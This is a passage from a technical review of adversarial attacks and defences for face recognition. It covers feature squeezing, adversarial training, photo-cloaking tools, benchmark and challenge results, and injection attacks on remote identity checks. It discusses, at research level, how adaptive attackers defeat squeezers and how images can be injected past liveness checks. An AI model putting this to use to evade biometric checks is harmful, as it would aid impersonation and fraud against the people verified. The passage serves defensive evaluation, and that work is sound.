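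Adversarial training scored low because the network was tested on larger pixel changes than it was trained on. With changes of up to 0.2 or 0.3, it did better than squeezing. The squeezer did well at 0.4 because most pixels in a digit are pure black or white, and a change of 0.4 cannot push them across the cutoff. The squeezer therefore erased most of the attack, and the trained network handled the rest.

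The attacker in this test ignored the squeezer. An attacker who knew about it could concentrate on the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, where a change of 0.4 can cross the cutoff. Such an attacker could do much more with a face image, because rounding smoothly shaded skin leaves the average change about the same size, and the trained network would still receive nearly the full attack. The 94.21% result is therefore weak evidence that the combination would protect a face matcher.

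Adaptive tests of similar combinations are less encouraging. Thermometer encoding, which is similar to colour reduction, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that shows which levels it exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding had also hidden the gradients during training, so the network was trained against a weak attack. Athalye and colleagues also found that PixelDefend, a learned denoiser, added no robustness to an adversarially trained network.

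He and colleagues found that combining weak defences adds little protection. When they combined three trained detectors on CIFAR-10, the change an attacker needed grew only from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason they offer is that images made to beat one detector also beat another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Combining defences helps most when an image that beats one usually fails against the next.

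*Countering Adversarial Examples* argues for combining defences. It reports 60% accuracy under an adaptive attack for a system with five different image transformations and networks trained on noisy images, compared with 1% for ordinary JPEG compression. The paper argues that an attacker would struggle to find one approximation that fits all five transformations. But an attacker could approximate each one separately and average the gradients, as Athalye and colleagues did for random transformations, and this might reduce accuracy below 60%. The training also used noise rather than adversarial examples, so the result is only weak evidence about adding squeezing to adversarial training.

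An engineer who wants both defences could include the squeezer in the training attack, through the approximation that Athalye and colleagues use. This would reduce the risk of training against a weak attack. The useful comparison would then be with a network that has only adversarial training, each tested against the best attack anyone can design for it.

### Photographs altered before they are posted

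To avoid recognition, some people perturb their photographs before posting them online. They can use Fawkes, a free program released in July 2020, or LowKey, a web service that followed in January 2021. Both tools use surrogate networks to choose changes that move a photograph's embedding away from the person's usual ones. If a company later collects the altered photographs and enrols the person with them, an ordinary picture from a street camera should not match. Researchers call this data poisoning because the perturbation is in the collected data, while the picture to be identified is clean.

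People had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times by April 2021. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no such tool can protect its users for long. Once a company has copied a photograph, the perturbation in it cannot change, so it has to fool every network the company later uses to improve its matcher, for as long as the person's face stays recognisable.

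They tested this on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, one person altered all their collected photographs, and the system then tried to identify them from clean ones. Against one ordinary network, the tools raised the error rate from 8% to between 55% and 77%. The researchers then tried two responses:

- **Retraining.** They ran public photographs of half the celebrities through the tools and fine-tuned the network to recognise both versions. The error rate for people who used the tools was then no higher than for anyone else.
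- **Waiting.** They switched to newer networks whose developers had not tried to resist these tools. The April 2021 version of Fawkes failed against MagFace, a network published a month earlier. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a face matcher built on CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

Updating the tool did not help people who had already posted photographs. The new version of Fawkes completely fooled one network when it was used on all of a person's pictures, but the network's error rate was 6% when half of the pictures carried the old perturbation and half the new one. A single unaltered photograph online was also enough to defeat the protection.

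Retraining against these tools is easier than adversarial training, which has to prepare a network for the worst perturbation an attacker can devise after seeing the finished network. A company that collects photographs only has to recognise perturbations that already exist. It can also keep its accuracy on clean pictures by using an accurate network first and a robust one when the match is weak. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues set up such a system so that fewer than 2% of clean pictures needed the robust network, and it was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

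The order is reversed at a border gate, where the owner chooses a defence first and the attacker can study it before presenting a perturbed photograph or wearing printed glasses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues agree that the attacker has the advantage there. Improving the gate later does not undo a successful crossing, whereas a better matcher can recognise old photographs that once seemed safe.

### Can photo cloaks still help?

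The argument assumes that companies improve their matchers. Not all of them will, and LowKey still defeated an ordinary ArcFace network in tests that Croft and colleagues published in 2025. A cloak may be worth using for someone who wants to avoid a careless or poorly funded searcher this year. But its protection is a bad reason to post photographs that person would otherwise keep private, which is the danger Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress most.

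They also mention a possible defence against retraining, in which a tool would make secret random choices for each person so that a company could not learn to undo one person's perturbation by studying another's. Nobody had designed such a tool at the time, and it would still be vulnerable to a company that waited. In *FoggySight* (2020) and similar proposals, people cooperate to hide one another's photographs from face searches. This could help someone with a few unaltered pictures online, but a company can get around it by searching only photographs from before the tools existed.

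Detecting altered photographs has a more ambiguous effect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector that found 99.8% of them, with almost no false alarms. *Data Leverage* (2020), which studies how the public can put pressure on technology companies, points out that if a company deletes poisoned data, the poisoning becomes a "data strike", a refusal to supply data. If the company deletes all of a person's altered photographs, that person has achieved much of what they wanted. But the company may instead keep the photographs and use a robust matcher, or the police may take an interest in people who try to hide.

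Developers have kept improving the perturbations. *Phantom* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026), a Samsung project, protects photographs against both face matching and face-swapping software. It alters only the face, changing each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. It computes the changes using three surrogate networks and tests them on a fourth, the target. Averaged over four targets, searches failed to rank the right person first 95.0% of the time for protected photographs, compared with 4% to 18% for unprotected ones. JPEG compression, blurring and resizing raised the match scores by no more than 10%.

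Those tests cover a company that happens to compress or shrink photographs. The main experiments do not include a matcher retrained on *Phantom* images or a newer generation of networks, the two responses that defeated Fawkes and LowKey. *Fragile by Design* (2025) gives another reason for doubt. It studied perturbations meant to stop image generators from learning a person's face and found that ordinary filters or a learned denoiser could remove the protection, though high-frequency perturbations were somewhat harder to remove.

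### Who benefits from a robust matcher

A matcher that ignores perturbations protects a phone's owner from impostors and helps a border agency find someone who is travelling under another name. It also helps a stalker identify a stranger whose photographs have been cloaked, or slightly altered to prevent recognition. The defence works the same way in each case, so a researcher who publishes a better one helps all three users.

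From a security point of view, the person who alters an image is the attacker and a missed match is a failure. But when people alter their photographs to avoid being matched by a company that collected them without consent, the company is the attacker. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues side with the people in the photographs, but build robust matchers to show that technical protection will not last. They conclude that those people need laws restricting face recognition.

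Robustness can also protect privacy. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, studied software that replaces real faces in video with synthetic ones. The software uses a face recognition network to control the new identity, and a perturbation that misleads this network can leave the original person recognisable. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, matchers recognised the original person in about 0.2% of cases without an attack. This rose to 8.5% when the attacker crafted the perturbation on a surrogate face network, and to 20.1% when they used the software's own network.

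Rosberg and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on adversarial examples, which helped against distortions such as artificial snow and fog. They also recommend a simple filter that weakened adversarial noise by removing fine detail. An attacker who knew about the filter could easily include it in the gradient calculation and would probably recover some of the attack's lost effect.

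## Adversarial training and feature squeezing compared on faces

An engineer choosing between adversarial training and feature squeezing would want to see both tested on the same matcher against the same attacks. The published tests that come closest are a 2020 benchmark and a 2025 competition, and a different defence did better in each.

### Nine defended networks in RobFR

*RobFR*, a benchmark from Tsinghua University in Beijing, covers 15 ordinary face networks, 9 defended ones and 2 commercial services. Three of the defended networks alter each image before matching, by compressing it as a JPEG, reducing its colour levels, or randomly resizing and padding it. The other six were adversarially trained on CASIA-WebFace images, with each pixel changed by at most 8 grey levels. One was trained with TRADES, and five were trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues using different training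 losses.

The researchers ran white-box attacks on pairs of LFW photographs and searched for the smallest change that reversed each decision. Each network used the threshold that made it most accurate on LFW. That threshold is far more lenient than a phone's.

The table gives median changes in grey levels, so a smaller change was enough for half of the pairs. The columns marked "largest" show the largest change to any value under the basic iterative method. Those marked "typical" show the root-mean-square change per value under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which keeps the overall change small. The first row gives the range over the 15 ordinary networks.

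| Defence | Clean accuracy, % | Dodging, largest | Impersonation, largest | Dodging, typical | Impersonation, typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2–99.7 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fewer colour levels | 99.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
| Adversarial training (Mądry) | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
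| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |

Adversarial training forced a dodging attacker using the basic iterative method to change the image about seven times as much as was needed to fool a typical undefended network. JPEG compression only doubled the change needed. Reducing the colour levels increased it even less, and for impersonation the change needed was within the range for undefended networks.

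Adversarial training has a smaller advantage against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which doesn't limit how much any single pixel value can change. The networks had trained against attacks with that limit. Against this attack, adversarial training tripled the change needed to fool them, instead of multiplying it by seven. Random resizing and padding did almost as well, while JPEG compression and colour reduction gave practically no protection.

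The results for squeezing under the basic iterative method are probably too favourable. When momentum was added to that attack, it needed slightly larger changes to defeat all 15 ordinary networks, but smaller changes to defeat the networks with JPEG compression or random resizing. Momentum averages gradients over many steps, so this reversal suggests that single-step gradients were unreliable and that the attack without momentum had not found the smallest change that would work. The adversarially trained networks show no such reversal.

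Adversarial training greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The two adversarially trained networks in the table misjudged about 9% of clean pairs, roughly 20 times as many as the networks with JPEG compression or fewer colour levels. The four networks that combined adversarial training with losses designed for face recognition did worse, with clean accuracy between 85.0% and 88.9%. At a stricter threshold, all of these networks would reject more genuine pairs.

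An engineer cannot avoid that trade-off by picking a more accurate ordinary network. *RobFR* reports that ArcFace and CosFace, which are accurate on clean photographs, were not substantially harder to attack, and that a network's architecture mattered more than its training loss. Small networks designed for phones were among the weakest. Even the best of the 15 ordinary networks failed under changes of less than two grey levels.

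### Training on patches in FACESEC

*RobFR* deals only with slight changes to the whole image. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) simulated patterns that people could wear: glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask covered with a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells. The only defence they tested was DOA, the form of adversarial training that prepares a network for rectangular patches. Their study therefore cannot compare training with squeezing, but it shows how well one kind of training works against other attacks.

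Without a defence, an attacker with full knowledge of any of the five networks dodged recognition with nearly every image. After retraining with DOA, VGGFace correctly recognised more than 70% of faces with glasses or stickers, but remained very vulnerable to the mask. Retraining cut the mask's success rate against FaceNet from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective. Against the other four networks, the mask still succeeded more than 70% of the time.

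DOA training failed against the mask on four networks and worked on the fifth, which is surprising because DOA trains on rectangles and the mask is a large, roughly rectangular area of colour. Tong and colleagues conclude that a defence has to be tested on several architectures and kinds of attack. The numbers are rough because the test used one photograph each of 100 people.

These networks were also classifiers with a fixed list of 100 people, which may make DOA look better than it would on a matcher that compares embeddings. When the attacker knew nothing about VGGFace, the glasses fooled the classifier version 23% of the time and the embedding version 79%. For stickers, the figures were 5% and 56%.

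A mild squeezer would probably do little against the mask, whose coloured cells are several pixels wide, like the stripes of face paint.

### A blurred matcher wins the 2025 challenge

The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition ranked the two kinds of defence together. The Portuguese company Youverse and the University of Coimbra organised it for the International Joint Conference on Biometrics. Tremoço and colleagues describe two tracks, one testing face matchers under attack and the other testing detectors of altered images.

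The organisers gave the teams photographs from CelebA and LFW, along with copies altered by ten attacks. The final test, which they kept secret, used good-quality photographs similar to those in visa applications, with 11,000 genuine and 100,000 impostor pairs. The organisers used these to make 44,000 dodging attacks with four methods and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two.

Two of the methods in the final test follow the gradients of a surrogate network. SI-FGSM averages them over several scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM, which was also among the ten practice attacks, concentrates its changes in small patches. The other two need no network. One draws a grid of black lines over the face, and the other changes the most significant bit of pixel values, the binary digit that affects the value most.

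Three teams appear in the final ranking of matchers:

- **Team-Roma** blurred each image and passed it to a FaceNet matcher that had already learned from CASIA-WebFace.
- **Gradient Ascent** cleaned each image with a large image-restoration network before matching. The team submitted two versions with almost identical results.
- **SaeidUCC** used a Siamese network, which runs two images through identical copies of one network to compare them. The team trained it on projected gradient descent attacks.

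The organisers ranked the entries by a robustness score:

(1 − equal error rate) × (1 − attack success rate)

A simple blur apparently beat adversarial training by a wide margin. Team-Roma won with an equal error rate of 25.93% and an attack success rate of 30.84%, for a score of 0.51 (0.7407 × 0.6916). Gradient Ascent's two entries each scored 0.42, and SaeidUCC came last with 0.24.

The results for each attack are less clear. In the table, "success" is the attack success rate and "EER" is the equal error rate, both in percent. The restoration columns show the better of Gradient Ascent's two entries.

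| Attack | Blur, success | Blur, EER | Restoration, success | Restoration, EER | Adversarial training, success | Adversarial training, EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.11 | – | 12.90 | – | 39.24 |
| Dodging, grid | 71.09 | 24.17 | 73.15 | 30.09 | 53.83 | 42.82 |
| Dodging, significant bits | 81.75 | 22.89 | 99.95 | 50.65 | 94.98 | 55.49 |
| Dodging, PI-FGSM | 40.63 | 11.68 | 27.57 | 16.65 | 41.15 | 39.74 |
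| Dodging, SI-FGSM | 14.00 | 6.46 | 20.81 | 15.03 | 41.30 | 39.78 |
| Impersonation, PI-FGSM | 19.84 | 7.09 | 13.87 | 13.04 | 46.82 | 41.09 |
| Impersonation, SI-FGSM | 6.10 | 4.48 | 10.86 | 12.45 | 47.08 | 41.15 |

### Why last place says little about adversarial training

SaeidUCC's matcher was close to random guessing even on clean photographs. Its equal error rate was 39.24%, compared with 50% for guessing and 4.11% for Team-Roma's matcher.

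The robustness score counts these clean errors twice. Suppose an attack changes nothing, the threshold is set at the clean equal error rate, and the success rate includes pairs the matcher would have misjudged without the attack. SaeidUCC's entry would then score 0.6076 × 0.6076, or 0.37, while Team-Roma's would score 0.92. Tremoço and colleagues don't state which threshold they used, but the numbers fit this reading. Against the two gradient-based dodging attacks, the adversarially trained matcher scored about 0.35, nearly the most it could have reached.

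Those attacks hardly affected it. PI-FGSM dodging raised its equal error rate by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 7.6 for the blurred matcher. The grid raised it by 3.6 points, compared with 20.1. SaeidUCC also had the best robustness score on the grid attack, 0.26 against Team-Roma's 0.22.

SaeidUCC's matcher had little accuracy left to lose, which may explain its stability as much as its training does. So this result doesn't show that adversarial training worked better, either.

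Adversarial training alone also does not explain a clean error rate of 39%. The adversarially trained networks in *RobFR* misjudged between 9% and 15% of clean LFW pairs, and those that Zhong and Deng fine-tuned lost almost no accuracy on LFW. Something else about the entry, such as its training data or design, probably went wrong.

The entries also differed in architecture and training photographs, and the challenge tested none of them without its defence, so it doesn't show how much of Team-Roma's result came from the blur. Team-Roma's matcher did very well on the two SI-FGSM attacks, but a good matcher without blur might also have resisted a perturbation made on another network. In the Turku thesis, Mahmoudifar compared a similar network with and without blur and found that blur gave partial protection.

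The attacks also favoured the blur because the organisers prepared them on a public ArcFace network and did not tailor them to the entries, so no attacker included the blur in the gradient calculation. Attackers who knew about the blur could probably recover much of their lost success, as they did with other squeezers. Adversarial training is meant to resist attackers who know the network, which the challenge did not test.

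### Why squeezing cannot undo a changed top bit

An ordinary colour value consists of eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The value 100 is 01100100 in binary, or 64 + 32 + 4. If an attacker flips the first bit, the value becomes 11100100, or 228.

Reducing colour levels discards small differences between values but keeps large ones, so it preserves most of the change this attack makes. With 4-bit colour, the original value of 100 becomes 102 and the altered value of 228 becomes 221, so the difference shrinks only from 128 levels to 119.

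Blur doesn't help much either if the attacker changes whole areas. Suppose the shading on a cheek runs smoothly from 120 to 135. Flipping the top bit adds 128 to values below 128 and subtracts 128 from the rest, so 120 becomes 248 and 135 becomes 7. The shading becomes a hard edge between near-white and near-black, and a blur one or two pixels wide only softens that edge. A median filter could repair single altered pixels, but not a large altered area.

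The attack succeeded 82% of the time against the winner and at least 95% against the others. The grid works more simply. It covers parts of the face, and no filter can recover what was underneath.

Yet the winner's equal error rate under the bit attack was only 23%. This differs from the 82% because the equal error rate is calculated with a threshold chosen after the attack. Most altered photographs scored too low to match at the original threshold, but still higher than most impostors did. An owner who knew that every photograph would be altered this way could lower the threshold and recognise most people again. In practice, owners have to set the threshold in advance, so the 82% is the more realistic figure for this attack.

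Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) presents these results as simple tricks beating systems that had withstood gradient attacks. That slightly overstates the systems' resistance, since PI-FGSM dodging succeeded against the winner 41% of the time. The simple tricks matter mainly where someone submits an image file and no person looks at it. Any human reviewer would notice a black grid or inverted shading, and a person walking past a camera cannot flip bits in its recording.

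### Detecting altered faces

In the detection track, five entries had to label each image as clean or altered. The AUC is the area under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Entry | Attacks missed, % | Clean images flagged, % | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19 | 3.47 | 0.9995 |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16 | 16.98 | 0.9992 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73 | 0.43 | 0.9888 |
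| Polish Samurai | 0.49 | 15.21 | 0.9967 |
| SaeidUCC | 100 | 0 | 0.4661 |

The winner, BioLab-0, is a small network that detects fine patterns. It was trained to recognise each of the ten practice attacks, rather than only to separate clean images from altered ones, and it adds up its scores for all ten. BioLab-1 uses the same design with a different number of training rounds and a different alarm threshold. Its AUC is almost the same, but it flagged five times as many clean images. A high AUC is therefore of limited use until the owner finds a threshold that works on new photographs.

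Team-Roma's detector is the one most similar to feature squeezing in this track. It gives a network the original image and several processed copies, including greyscale and JPEG versions. The network can then learn how processing affects clean and altered photographs, whereas the detector by Xu and colleagues uses a fixed rule. Team-Roma's detector had by far the fewest false alarms of the working detectors.

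But its AUC fell to 0.77 on the grid, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. None of the attacks used in training drew lines across the face, so the drop seems to reflect the usual weakness of trained detectors against unfamiliar attacks. Black lines also survive compression and conversion to greyscale, so the processed copies may have been little help in detecting the grid.

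False alarms matter more in practice than in these tests, because real attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 submitted photographs are altered. BioLab-0 would catch practically all 10 but also flag about 347 unaltered ones, so only one alarm in 36 would be real. Team-Roma's detector would catch about nine and raise 43 false alarms. Someone who processes passport applications might well prefer it, despite its lower ranking.

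SaeidUCC's detector classified every image as clean. The same team submitted the adversarially trained matcher, so this result is one more reason not to judge adversarial training by that entry.

### Why dodging did more damage this time

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that disrupting a genuine match is generally easier than impersonating someone. In Mahmoudifar's test, impersonation was much easier. The results are compatible because the tests differed in attacks, access and thresholds.

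The choice of attacks accounts for part of the difference. The organisers used the grid and the bit changes, the two most successful methods in the challenge, only for dodging. Damage to a photograph makes it less like other pictures of the same person, but there is no reason to expect it to look more like one particular stranger.

The organisers used SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM for both dodging and impersonation, and with these attacks dodging still succeeded about twice as often against Team-Roma and Gradient Ascent. The exception was SaeidUCC's matcher, against which impersonation succeeded about 47% of the time and dodging about 41%. Tremoço and colleagues nevertheless describe dodging as consistently more successful across all teams.

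The attacker's access to the target network probably explains much of the rest. Mahmoudifar's attacker could calculate the target network's gradients, while the challenge relied on transfer from a surrogate. Differences between the surrogate and the target hinder impersonation more than dodging, because an impersonator has to bring the embedding close to one particular embedding, while a dodger can move it in almost any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from that of the person's enrolled photograph.

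*RobFR* supports this explanation because it used the same thresholds for both kinds of access. With white-box access, impersonation needed a smaller change than dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary networks. Among attacks transferred to Microsoft's commercial face service, dodging succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation 65.0%. The benchmark's general conclusion that impersonation is harder fits its transfer results but not its white-box results.

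The threshold could also have contributed, since the lenient one in Turku made impersonation easier. If the challenge used stricter thresholds, they would have favoured dodging, but nobody can say how much without knowing what the thresholds were.

### What a fair comparison would look like

A fair test would compare four versions of one pretrained face network: one with no defence, one with feature squeezing, one with adversarial training, and one with both. The undefended version should get as much extra training on clean photographs as the adversarially trained one gets on perturbed ones. Otherwise researchers could mistake the effect of extra training for that of the defence.

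They would then proceed as follows:

1. Set a separate threshold for each version at the same false acceptance rate on clean impostor pairs, and keep it fixed.
2. Measure how many clean genuine pairs each version rejects.
3. Attack every version with full knowledge of its defence, including the squeezer in the gradient calculation, and repeat the attack with more steps and random starts until it stops improving.
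4. Run the same transfer attacks against all four versions.
5. Repeat the attacks for several budgets, separately for dodging and impersonation, and add changes that neither defence prepares for, such as grids and printed glasses.

The results should show errors on clean images separately from the errors that the attack adds. A single score, like the one in the challenge, can hide a matcher's poor accuracy when the attack adds few errors, or a weak defence when the matcher is accurate on clean images.

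The comparison also needs to test each defence at several strengths. A heavier blur or a larger training budget usually increases resistance but also causes more errors on clean images, so comparing only one setting of each could favour either defence by accident. If the researchers tried several settings, they could compare the versions that reject the same share of clean genuine pairs, for example 2%, and see which resists attack better.

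The challenge's private test set would be large enough for a moderately strict version of this test. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, its 100,000 impostor pairs would produce about 100 false matches, enough to set a threshold fairly reliably. A comparison at a phone's one-in-a-million rate would need a far larger test set.

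## What deployed face recognition systems do against perturbed images

Researchers usually start a test with an image they have already altered. To attack a deployed system, someone must first get an altered image to the matcher, and many of the protections that manufacturers document are meant to prevent this. How well these protections work depends largely on who controls the camera.

| | Phone unlock | Remote identity check | Police or border search |
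|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the camera | The phone's maker, through its hardware | The applicant | The authority |
| Where an attacker could alter the image | On their own face | On their face, in an uploaded file or in the video stream | On their face, or in a photograph they submit for a passport or visa |
| Gain from dodging | Almost none | A second account under another name | Escape from a search |
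| Gain from impersonation | The owner's data and payments | An account in the victim's name | Travel under the victim's name |

Adversarial training would change the matching network in all three settings. Feature squeezing would come just before matching, after the software has aligned and cropped the face. On a phone, the network and the squeezing step would both run on the device, and in the other two settings they would usually run on a server. A passport office could also run a squeezing detector on each photograph before enrolling it.

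### Unlocking a phone

An iPhone matches faces using infrared pictures and depth maps rather than ordinary colour photographs. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, its camera system projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face to measure its depth, and also takes an infrared picture. The phone digitally signs a sequence of these pictures and depth maps and sends it to the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the device that does the matching. The camera system randomises the sequence and projects a random pattern specific to each device.

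These measures block several ways of using a perturbed image. An attacker who bypasses the camera and feeds an image file into the phone would need a valid signature. A recording of an earlier unlock would probably have the wrong sequence. A printed photograph should fail the depth check because it is flat, no matter how the attacker has altered the image.

An attacker can still try printed glasses or face paint, because they are worn on a real head. But the pattern would have to work in infrared, where inks of different colours can look alike, and the depth map would still show the attacker's own features. Face ID reportedly rejected volunteers wearing face paint, but a thief would need it to accept him as the phone's owner.

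The phone also requires a passcode after a restart or 48 hours without an unlock, according to Help Net Security's *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects*. A thief who starts designing a pair of glasses only after stealing the phone therefore has at most two days. A thief could prepare the glasses beforehand, but would have only five attempts to test them.

### What makers disclose about their matchers

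Neither *Biometric security* nor Apple's *Facial matching security* mentions adversarial training or feature squeezing. Apple trains a separate network to spot photographs and masks. Like adversarial training, this uses attacks as training data, but it teaches the network to reject fakes, not to match faces correctly despite perturbations. Apple could be using either defence without mentioning it on these pages.

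Attacks by outsiders can't show which defenses other companies use. Researchers have attacked services from Amazon, Microsoft and Tencent, but they saw only scores or decisions. If few attacks succeed, the reason could be adversarial training, a strict threshold or a poor choice of surrogate model. Kilany and Mahfouz suggest that designers are already building models to withstand white-box attacks, but this general remark isn't evidence about any particular product.

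### Checking identity at a distance

A bank that opens accounts online typically asks the applicant for an identity document and a selfie or short video, then compares the two faces. The applicant's own phone or computer takes the pictures, so an attacker can tamper with the device.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of an international standard, describes two ways to inject an image. The attacker can replace the camera with something the software accepts as one, such as a virtual camera or a phone emulator. The attacker can also leave the real camera running and swap its data before it reaches the matcher, for example by intercepting the app's calls to the camera.

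The table lists protections from the draft. The last column gives each one's likely effect on a perturbed image, inferred from how it works, not from tests.

| Protection | How it works | Likely effect on a perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Device checks | Software looks for virtual cameras, emulators and modified phones | Blocks injection whatever the image shows, but not printed glasses |
| Signed images | Cryptography shows whether anyone changed the image in transit | Blocks changes made after signing |
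| Challenge to the user | The user turns their head or performs another action on request | Stops a prepared photograph, but not an attacker who alters live video of themselves |
| Challenge to the camera | The server makes the camera change focus and looks for the effect | Stops most prepared images, but not live video from a real camera with small changes added |
| Artifact detection | Software looks for traces of manipulation, such as blur around the mouth | May miss slight changes to pixels |
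| Human review | A trained operator looks at the images or talks to the applicant | Can catch impersonation, if the operator sees the case |

Challenges work better when the attacker cannot predict them. If a system asks only for "left, then right" or "right, then left", one prepared video has a 50% chance of matching. With 100 equally likely sequences, the chance falls to 1%. The draft recommends that the server choose the sequence and encrypt it before sending, so that an attacker cannot read or change it.

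Random challenges are much less useful against slight perturbations than against deepfakes. Someone who injects a deepfake has to make a false face move convincingly, while an attacker who injects live video of their own face, with small changes to the pixels, moves naturally. The liveness check would correctly detect a living person, and the error would occur in the matcher. The attacker would need a perturbation that keeps working as the head turns, or a computer fast enough to calculate a new one for each frame. That is harder than altering a single photograph, but liveness checks do nothing specific to prevent it.

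A feature-squeezing detector would help in this case, and the draft's scheme would class it as artifact detection. Tremoço and colleagues also point out that a detector is easier to add to an existing face recognition system than a new matcher, because it can be a separate module.

Human review helps against impersonation only if an operator sees the case. The draft describes some services that review every application within 72 hours and others that send an operator only low-scoring cases. A successful impersonation has a high score, so the second kind of service would accept it without human review. In the first kind, the operator could compare the applicant's face with the document and might notice that they belong to different people, since a slight perturbation doesn't change how a face looks to a human. The operator would still make mistakes, as the volunteers in the *StyleAT* study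 did even with unaltered photographs.

Signed images offer the broadest protection against injection, but many webcams cannot produce them. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts at the European Association for Biometrics (EAB), an industry and research group, consider signing inside the camera technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon.

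### Searching for a face

Police and border agencies usually control their own cameras, so a person who wants to avoid a match has to alter their appearance. An agency may also accept photographs from the public, which are easier to alter. A perturbation in an uploaded passport photograph could stay in the collection for years and affect every search that includes the photograph, although printing, scanning or compressing the image might weaken the perturbation. If the passport office takes the photograph itself, the applicant has no chance to alter the image before it is submitted.

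An applicant could also try to submit one photograph that matches two people. Criminals can already do this with a morph, a blend of two faces that lets both people use the same passport. A perturbation could in principle have the same effect without a visible blend.

Human review protects against false matches better than against missed ones. If a perturbed photograph brings up an innocent person, an officer can compare the faces and reject the match. If a search returns only candidates above a threshold and a wanted person scores below it, the officer has no match to review. A search that always returns the best 20 candidates may still include that person, but the officer has to look through 20 faces every time.

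EAB experts regard border gates as generally more resistant than other systems to presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update, but warn that the gates' increasing use of digital transmission could expose them to injected false data. To inject it, an attacker would have to get into the agency's equipment or network, which is much harder than installing a virtual camera at home.

### What reported fraud shows

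Companies that sell identity checks have reported more injection attacks through virtual cameras and phone emulators, according to ID Tech's *New standard introduced for assessing biometric injection attacks*. These companies have an interest in reporting a rise, but Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs gives a plausible explanation for it in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. Good liveness checks easily recognise an image on a screen held up to the camera, so attackers have a reason to bypass the camera.

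Injection is also more profitable, because an attacker who has found a way to inject data can repeat the attack many times, whereas a presentation attack takes manual work each time. Biometric Update cites a forecast of more than 4 billion injection attacks by 2028, but the forecast comes from a market report it publishes itself and is not a count of fraud. In Biometric Update's sponsored article *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), David Yambay of the testing laboratory iBeta calls a $25 million deepfake fraud in Hong Kong the turning point for the industry. The fraudsters deceived an employee on a video call, not a face matcher.

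These accounts concern replays, deepfakes and emulators, and offer no evidence that criminals use calculated perturbations. Criminals may have little need for them, since someone who can inject video can inject a deepfake of the victim, which should produce a match on almost any face recognition system without a surrogate model or gradient calculation. Perturbations would become more attractive if deepfake detectors improved.

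Fraud reports could also miss perturbed images. A company notices a virtual camera because its software checks for one, but a slightly altered photograph that passes looks like an ordinary match. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried using perturbed images.

### Fifty thousand false alarms a day

If a service handles a million honest logins a day, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 50,000 of them. If there were also 100 attacks and the detector caught 85, it would flag about 590 honest logins for each attack it caught. At one minute per case, reviewing all the alarms would take about 835 hours a day, or the full working day of more than 100 people.

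The service could instead ask flagged users for a second picture. If the second result did not depend on the first, only 2,500 honest users would fail twice. The real number would be higher, because problems such as poor lighting would often affect both pictures. A retry also gives attackers a second chance. Fifteen of the 100 pass on the first attempt, and about 13 of the other 85 would pass on the second, nearly doubling the number who succeed.

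A third option is to clean the flagged images and match the cleaned copies. Kilany and Mahfouz note that cleaning only the images flagged as adversarial avoids the high false rejection rate of cleaning every image. If cleaning made the matcher reject 2% of honest users, a service would turn away 20,000 people a day by cleaning every image and 1,000 by cleaning only the flagged ones. An attacker who knew about this would try to make an image that still matched after cleaning, as adaptive attacks on squeezing already do.

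To limit false alarms to 50 a day, the detector would need a false alarm rate of 0.005%. Even at the 0.43% that Team-Roma's detector reached in the 2025 challenge, it would raise 4,300 a day.

### Running costs and new thresholds

For a million logins, a detector with three squeezers adds 3 million runs of the network. If each run takes a hundredth of a second, one processor could do them all in a little over eight hours.

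Live video takes far more computation. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras, each seeing five faces at a time and recording 25 frames a second. Matching every face in every frame takes 125,000 runs a second, or 1,250 processors at the same speed. Adding the detector raises that to 5,000 processors. The city could avoid most of this computation by choosing one clear frame per person.

A watchlist system could also run the detector only on faces that match someone on the list. That would take little compute and would still catch people who impersonate someone on the list. But it would miss dodging, the attack that matters most for a watchlist, because a successful dodge produces no match to check.

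Adversarial training adds no such computation when the system is in use, but it adds computation during training. Apple used more than a billion images to develop its matching networks. One ordinary training pass through a billion images takes a billion forward and backward runs of the network, while adversarial training with a seven-step attack takes about 8 billion.

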